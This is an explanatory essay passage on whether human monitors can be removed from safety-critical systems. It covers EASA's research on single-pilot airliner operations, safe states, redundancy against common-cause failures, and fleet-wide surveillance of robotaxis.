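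### Can an airliner fly with one pilot at the controls?

Large airliners in Europe must have two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. In these "extended minimum-crew operations", a pilot would fly alone for about two to two and a half hours at a time. Whole flights with a single pilot could come later.

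The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. The researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and ran experiments in two high-fidelity flight simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

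Removing the second pilot is difficult largely because that pilot monitors the first as well as the aircraft. A simulation study suggested that pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague has become incapacitated. They can see sweating or a change in skin colour, and they can ask questions. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as accurate as a pilot at detecting incapacitation, especially when it is partial. Software could look for illogical control inputs, but a pilot may go a long time in cruise without making any, so the software could take much longer to detect a problem.

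The sleeping pilot is also a poor emergency replacement. Grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. A rule could forbid the pilot to fly or make decisions during that time, but participants in the simulator found such a rule hard to follow when something had gone wrong. One of the experiments found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, but it had few participants.

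Even toilet breaks are a problem, because the pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in and healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between breaks. If the need is urgent, one pilot may be away from the controls while the other is still half asleep. Rutten and colleagues also found no replacement for two pilots checking each other's work.

None of this proves that the proposal would be less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they could not assess how well those systems would work. But two-pilot flying is already very safe, so EASA was right to put the burden of proof on the change. In 2025 it accepted that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) reports that the outcome was unsurprising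 because the agency had said in January that cockpits would have to change first. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had also moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flying first. This is a good way to test a device such as an incapacitation detector, because engineers can compare its alerts with what the second pilot notices while that pilot is still there to help. It is a weaker test of how the whole arrangement would work with one pilot, because the second pilot will correct some errors before anyone records them. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, doubts that the risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. Its members have jobs at stake, but they also know what a second pilot does beyond the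 job description.

### What can replace a monitor?

A safe state is the simplest replacement for the human monitor. If a system can detect a problem and stop without causing harm, nobody has to take over immediately. But stopping can also cause harm, for example when a stationary robotaxi blocks a fire engine. A safe state also doesn't help with failures the system doesn't detect.

Redundancy lets a system keep working when a part fails. Suppose each of two computers fails once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in a million flights. But if 5% of failures have a cause that affects both computers, such as a software error or a power cut, both fail about once in 20,000 flights, 50 times as often. Adding a third identical computer would hardly help, because the common cause would affect that one too. The safety systems at Three Mile Island were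 at least duplicated, but a few valves and mistakes made them ineffective. Redundant parts therefore need to differ in design, power supply and sensors. A human monitor can provide some of this difference, which is another reason to find out what they catch before removing them.

Surveillance of a whole fleet can reveal failures too rare for any one monitor to learn from. If a type of error happens once in a million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year will encounter it about once a century. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so they will encounter it about four times a week. Engineers can then correct the software in every car, but the fix protects only later passengers. If the engineers need two weeks to recognise the pattern, about eight errors will happen first, which is far too many if one of them could kill hundreds of people.

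Surveillance also needs someone with the power to halt operations. California's motor vehicle department used this power when it barred Waymo from freeways. A company can act faster because it sees its own data first, but it loses money by stopping. The expected-value test applies here too, because halting a fleet over a false alarm strands passengers, while missing a real fault lets it recur across the fleet. OpenAI's rule is to stop a flagged process unless staff clear it in time, which makes sense when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

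How well these measures work depends on how quickly a failure does harm and whether there is a safe state.

| | Safe state available | No safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Slow failure | The system stops and asks for help | An alarm calls a skilled person, who has time to understand the problem |
| Fast failure | The system stops by itself and people investigate afterwards | The system must handle the failure by itself and keep working |

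Automated trading can do a great deal of damage before a person works out what has gone wrong, but an exchange or a trading firm can program it to stop. An airliner with a fuel leak in cruise cannot stop, but its crew may have an hour to deal with the leak. The hardest case is a fast failure with no safe state, such as a fault in an airliner's flight controls just after take-off. A person is too slow to help, stopping would be fatal, and surveillance of the fleet comes too late for those on board. Safety then depends on redundancy and on evidence gathered before the system enters service, when evidence about rare failures is scarcest. Bainbridge argues that such a system should not be built without a reliable automatic response.

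A heart pacemaker can work safely without continuous human monitoring, even though it has to work from beat to beat and cannot safely stop in a patient who depends on it. Its task is narrow and its surroundings vary relatively little, so its designers can test it in most of the conditions it will meet. Designers of a system that acts just as fast in traffic or on the open internet cannot test it as thoroughly. They can limit how fast it acts or what it can reach, or create a safe state, for example by making its actions reversible. If they can do none of these things, the system is too dangerous to use, and a human monitor would not make it any safer.
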